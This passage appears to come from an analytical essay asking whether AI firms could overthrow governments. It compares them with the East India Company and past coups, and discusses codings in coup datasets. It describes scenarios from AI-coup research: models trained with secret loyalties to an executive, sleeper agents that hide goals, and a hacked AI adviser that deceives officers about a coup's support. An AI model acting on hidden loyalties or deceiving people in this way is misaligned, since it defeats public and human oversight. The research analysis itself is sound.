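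Cotra suggests two rules, both of which would need an outside body to check compliance. Firms would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The first rule would make it harder for firms to hoard models, but a model that is good at designing weapons would then be for sale. The second seems better to me in principle, but it works only if inspectors can detect a hidden loyalty.

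### Replacing the people a coup needs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and employees can tell a journalist. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Advanced AI could weaken these protections through three risk factors:

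- Open loyalty to a leader. A president or general replaces people with AI systems that obey that one person, even when the orders are illegal.
- Secret loyalty. AI systems appear to serve the public or the army but actually work for someone else, such as the head of the firm that built them.
- Exclusive access. A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

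The first factor mostly helps people who already run a state, while a firm's leaders are better placed to exploit the other two. To create a secret loyalty, a chief executive might replace the firm's engineers with AI systems that follow the executive's orders. Those systems would build the loyalty into the next model, which would pass it to its successors, and eventually an army would buy one of those successors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about models that firms use internally, describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new system before anyone outside the firm does.

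There is some evidence that building a secret loyalty into an AI model is technically possible. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anybody noticing. They expected this to change once AI did most AI research, because fewer people would be watching.

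A coup might not need many machines. Davidson and colleagues cite coups that took 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and only ten in Ghana. A force this small is enough only if everyone stronger, including foreign governments, decides not to intervene. Mir Jafar's cavalry stood aside at Plassey, as Árbenz's officers did in Guatemala, but in Gabon French troops put the president back in office within days.

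The report describes four ways to get military force through AI. Three require an army that has already deployed autonomous weapons, which a plotter could command openly, control through secret loyalties built into them, or hack. The fourth is to build a new force. In one scenario, a firm automates its own work, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories run by robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the factories make small drones that attack officials and commanders. The report calls this more plausible than a firm secretly building an army from the start.

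Automation can also protect a ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that security forces restrain a government because they can overthrow it or let others do so, and that AI could weaken this restraint. That would make a ruler safer from ITT's and Zemurray's methods, since an army of machines has no unhappy paymaster like Mir Jafar for a company to bribe. A company would gain from automation only if it could control the machines, and the firm that supplies them is better placed to do that than any other company.

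*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI. It notes that people carried out that coup, but suggests that an AI agent might organise a similar one remotely. Chile is a poor model for a sudden takeover, because the crisis had been building for months. An AI organiser would still have needed the officers, and many of them already wanted Allende gone. The case better illustrates the worry that an AI system could help plotters find one another.

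Davidson and colleagues explain how a coup could happen if AI develops as they expect, but they do not estimate how many people would try to seize power or how likely an executive would be to attempt it.

### How close is the East India Company?

William Dalrymple and the political scientist Allison Stanger have both compared technology firms with the East India Company. Dalrymple did so in a New York Times essay of August 2026, which DT Next reprinted as *How the worlds most powerful company was dismantled*. Stanger did so in *Efficiency − or empire?* in early 2025 and in "The AI Raj" that September. (Roughly) Daily excerpts the latter in *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*.

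Stanger and Dalrymple disagree about what the East India Company's charter of 1600 allowed. Stanger writes that it let the Company set up trading posts, negotiate with rulers and defend its business, and "nothing more". Dalrymple writes that it authorised the Company to wage war and run colonies. Stanger's version fits better with the fact that from 1661 the Company held powers to raise troops and make peace. In both versions the Crown gave the Company its powers, whereas no government has given an AI firm the right to make war.

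Dalrymple contrasts technology firms, which have no soldiers, with the East India Company, which had 200,000 in 1803, about twice as many as the British Army. The Company had a much smaller force when it first overthrew a ruler, since Clive had only about 3,000 men at Plassey, but AI firms don't have even that many.

Dalrymple mentions two modern substitutes for an army. One is military contracts, and the other is the US Army's decision in 2025 to make executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a Reserve unit. Both bring firms closer to the state's armed forces without giving them forces of their own. Musk's Starlink satellite network is a better example. In 2022 Musk declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Ukraine could not easily replace the service, so one businessman had real power to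 affect a war, but removing a president would take far more.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, also compares today's technology giants with the Company. According to the essay, they may lack the Company's economic and military power, but their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. That influence would help a firm persuade a government or voters, but would not help it fight.

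An AI firm has no soldiers, so it would currently need insiders even more than Clive did. Future AI might reduce this need by replacing the soldiers who carry out a coup and the officials who run the country afterwards. A firm whose AI could collect taxes and answer letters would have less need for an insider like Mir Jafar. But it would still need most of the country's officials to accept the system, unless it could do without them from the first day.

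An American AI firm trying to remove a foreign government would depend on its own government. Dalrymple notes that the East India Company had "charter and Crown" behind it, whereas Musk answers only to "a share price and his own convictions". He means that Musk is less accountable, which is true, but Musk also has less state protection. Clive had the Royal Navy's help, but an American firm that attacked a foreign government without its own government's permission would be committing crimes at home.

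In the worst scenarios in Cotra's and Davidson's arguments, the AI firm's target is its own government, whereas the companies in the earlier cases targeted foreign rulers. Those companies still needed their own governments to accept the result, a constraint that a firm would escape by overthrowing its own government. But the firm would also face that country's army, police and courts from the start, as well as foreign governments with reason to fear what it might do next. The company cases are little help in predicting how such a fight would go, and ordinary coups are a better comparison.

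The East India Company's officers in Bengal were months of travel away from anyone in London who could stop them. But police can easily reach an AI firm's headquarters, and much of its equipment is in large data centers that it cannot move.

Foreign governments are in a weaker position, because an AI firm can reach their ministries through the internet but their police can't reach the firm's executives. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, which reports on an article by Emanuele Rossi, states still control military force but depend on AI that they often neither develop nor own. Rossi worries mainly that Washington can unilaterally cut off other countries' access to American AI. An allied government could therefore lose a system it needs if the firm, the firm's home government or both decided to withdraw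 it.

**Speed.** Stanger argues that a process that took the Company generations now takes months. The Company won the right to mint money for the Crown in 1677 and to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. In 2025 Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office for cutting waste, was reportedly able within weeks to alter federal payment records. "The AI Raj," in a passage reprinted in The Jackpot's piece of the same name, adds that a congressional investigation takes months or years, while a firm can change its software overnight.

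DOGE did move faster than the Company, but it is a weak example of a company taking over a state. President Trump gave Musk that access, and Musk's time in the White House was short. Mir Jafar, by contrast, could not dismiss the army that had put him on the throne. The Company's rise was less gradual than Stanger suggests. It replaced the nawab within weeks of its agreement with Mir Jafar, and only taking over Bengal's army and revenue took years.

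Plots leak because people talk, as Somoza did in 1952, or write things down, as ITT's executives did. If AI did the planning, fewer people would know about the plot, which may be AI's greatest advantage to a plotter. As of April 2025, according to Davidson and colleagues, no rule required a firm to disclose publicly what its internal models could do. An army of drones would still need factories, materials and electricity, which are harder to hide than a plan. Payments to politicians or officers would also leave traces, much as they did in 1970.

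Of the six points, AI would most change the need for insiders and the risk of leaks. An AI firm today is clearly worse placed than the Company was on force, distance and legal backing, at least if it acts alone.

### What a state can do to a firm

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists many ways for states to weaken AI firms. A government can sue a firm for abusing a monopoly, fine it, ban its exports or make it pass safety tests. It can also restrict the firm's access to advanced chips, public cloud computing and the electricity grid. A firm can threaten to move abroad, but it can't move the power stations that supply it, and the next government would have similar powers.

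Some of these tools are slow. Davidson and colleagues point out that antitrust cases often take years and that a monopoly can be legal in the United States. A remedy as slow as the one against United Fruit would come too late if a firm could gain a decisive lead within months. Rich companies can also buy influence over lawmakers. By Dalrymple's count, about 40 per cent of British MPs owned shares in the East India Company.

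Governments can move much faster when their leaders want to. In October 2020 Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators. Within days his finance company, Ant Group, lost its stock market listing, two days before trading was due to start. Regulators later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. Dalrymple takes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that the American state can also still prevail over companies when it chooses to. But American courts limited what the administration could do to Anthropic, and a firm planning something illegal could use them to gain time.

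Competition is another obstacle. If several firms have similar AI, a government can turn to one for help against another, and rivals can examine a suspicious model. It is hard to say how long firms will remain this close. Davidson and colleagues expected rising costs, faster research or government centralisation to reduce the number of leading developers, though cheaper methods and theft could help others catch up. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research as the previous three years had brought. In that case, a firm four months behind would trail the leader by about as much as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trailed ChatGPT.

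The gap is hard to measure even now. An American government centre estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Free Press Journal. DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two months. If a firm pulled far ahead, its rivals and government might not find out straight away.

Another reason Cotra is wary of relying on competition is that a close race leaves each firm less time to make sure its AI stays under human control. Trying to keep several firms evenly matched could reduce the risk of one firm taking power but increase the risk that none of them can control its AI.

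The state could also take over the firms. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that such a dangerous technology should not belong to oligarchs. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacks the Trump administration for taking ownership stakes in private companies. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought full or partial nationalisation much more likely than a firm overpowering a state, but worried that it would give the executive branch control over the goals the models are trained to pursue.

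Linch's worry seems right. If the government took over an AI firm, the firm's chief executive could no longer use the AI against it, but a president could end up with the same power and fewer outsiders able to check it. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and advise against putting all advanced AI in a single project unless other risks make it necessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also treats a country, a company and a single person as possible holders of extreme power.

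Singh and Reuel also object to treating states and firms as natural enemies. Governments give firms subsidies, chips and protection from antitrust law, and firms give governments weapons and surveillance. In the near future, an AI firm is therefore more likely to help its home government against a foreign ruler than to act alone against either. That would be closer to Chile or Guatemala than to Plassey, except that an intelligence agency might badly need a firm's best model, whereas the CIA had little need for ITT's money.

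### Does hacking change the balance?

Of the AI abilities a firm could use against a government, finding flaws in software has improved fastest, and AI is now very good at it. The heads of cyber security in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, have warned that new models could make existing assessments of cyber risk obsolete "in months, not years", according to Free Press Journal. A firm that wanted to remove a ruler could use such a model to spy on officials, find material for blackmail and disrupt communications.

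Breaking into a ministry's computers does not give an intruder control of the ministry, because its staff can switch the machines off and keep taking orders from the minister. Davidson and colleagues think hacking could supply the force for a coup only once armies have widely deployed weapons that fight without people. No army has yet replaced most of its soldiers with such weapons.

A more immediate danger is that hacking could change what officers believe. In another of the report's scenarios, an army relies on one AI system for advice. A few officers who want to overthrow the government hack it so that it tells everyone else the coup already has wide support and has effectively succeeded, and the rest of the army stays in barracks. This needs no robot soldiers and works through officers' expectations, as the fear of an American invasion did in Guatemala. An AI adviser that every officer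 used and trusted would reach far more of the people whose decisions matter than the CIA's fake rebel radio station did.

A firm that supplied the AI adviser might not need to hack it. But officers can telephone one another, and an army that buys advice from several firms would notice if one system disagreed with the rest. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy from several suppliers, though mainly to keep one hidden loyalty from controlling everything.

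Defenders have the technology too. If a firm reports a flaw it finds, the software's developers can repair it before anyone exploits it, and large governments can get strong models of their own. A small country with old software and few specialists would be much more exposed. Better hacking therefore gives firms more power mostly against weaker foreign governments, and mostly by helping firms plan and persuade. To remove a well-defended government, a firm would still need officers willing to act or machines that could take their place.

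### How would four removals go into the record?

The historical datasets were hard to apply to fruit and telephone companies, and they would be similarly hard to apply to AI firms. The table applies the Archigos rules to four invented cases. Its third column uses the roles from the proposed table of companies that would accompany the main data.

| Invented case | Likely exit coding in Archigos | The firm's role | Would the coding reveal the firm? |
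|---|---|---|---|
| A firm funds an opposition party, which wins an election | Regular | Paid insiders | No |
| Officers use a firm's AI to plan and carry out a coup | Irregular, by the military | Helped to plan or supplied force, if it knowingly took part | No |
| A firm's home government uses its AI to seize a foreign leader | Foreign removal | None from the sale alone | No |
| A firm takes control of a country itself | Irregular; finer code unclear | Supplied force | Only if its leader becomes the listed ruler |

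Suppose a firm spends $500 million on an opposition party that promises to repeal a tax on data centres. The president loses by one percentage point and leaves office on time. Archigos would record a regular exit, and a dataset of coups would omit the event. Both are correct, because the voters removed the president. The company table would record the payment but not whether it decided the election. If the payment was legal and public, many people would call this ordinary politics, which is a good reason for the table to describe what a firm did without calling it a coup.

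**The officers' coup.** The right entry depends on what the firm knew. If colonels used an ordinary subscription to plan their coup, the firm was a supplier and had no role in the removal. If its staff adapted the system for them, the firm helped to plan the coup, and if it also gave the colonels control of armed drones, it supplied force. Archigos would record an irregular exit by the military in all three cases. A coder might add "with foreign support" if the firm was foreign, but readers would probably take that to mean a foreign government. If the firm was domestic, the officers would appear to have acted alone.

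A government might send troops to seize a foreign president and use a firm's AI to choose the route and time. This would be coded as a foreign removal, as the capture of Maduro would be. The code would correctly identify who removed the president, and selling the software does not by itself give the firm a role. The firm would have one if its executives had urged the government to act, for instance because the president had seized their data centres. The exit code would be the same in both cases, so a researcher counting foreign removals couldn't tell which ones a company had asked for.

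Suppose a chief executive uses the firm's drones to surround parliament, and the president resigns. The exit is irregular, but none of the more specific codes fits well. The drones aren't part of the country's military, and a company isn't obviously a group of "rebels", so a coder might choose the residual category. Even if the firm were foreign, this wouldn't count as a foreign removal, because that category requires another state. The Leader Survival Data could record that a foreign company had installed the next ruler, because one of its answers covers non-domestic organisations, but that answer wouldn't fit a domestic firm.

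If the chief executive became head of government, Archigos, a dataset of national leaders, would list them as the new ruler, and anyone who recognised the name could identify the firm. But the executive might prefer to keep the president in office, and the dataset would then show no change of leader. The nawabs of Bengal kept their title after the East India Company took over their defence and revenue. Davidson and colleagues mention a modern version, in which a firm with a monopoly on AI grows faster than the rest of the economy until it owns most of the country's resources and governs in practice, perhaps without breaking any law.

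The dataset would then show no exit. Archigos should list whoever actually holds power, but a coder would first have to find out that the president was taking orders from a company, and the company would have good reason to hide that.
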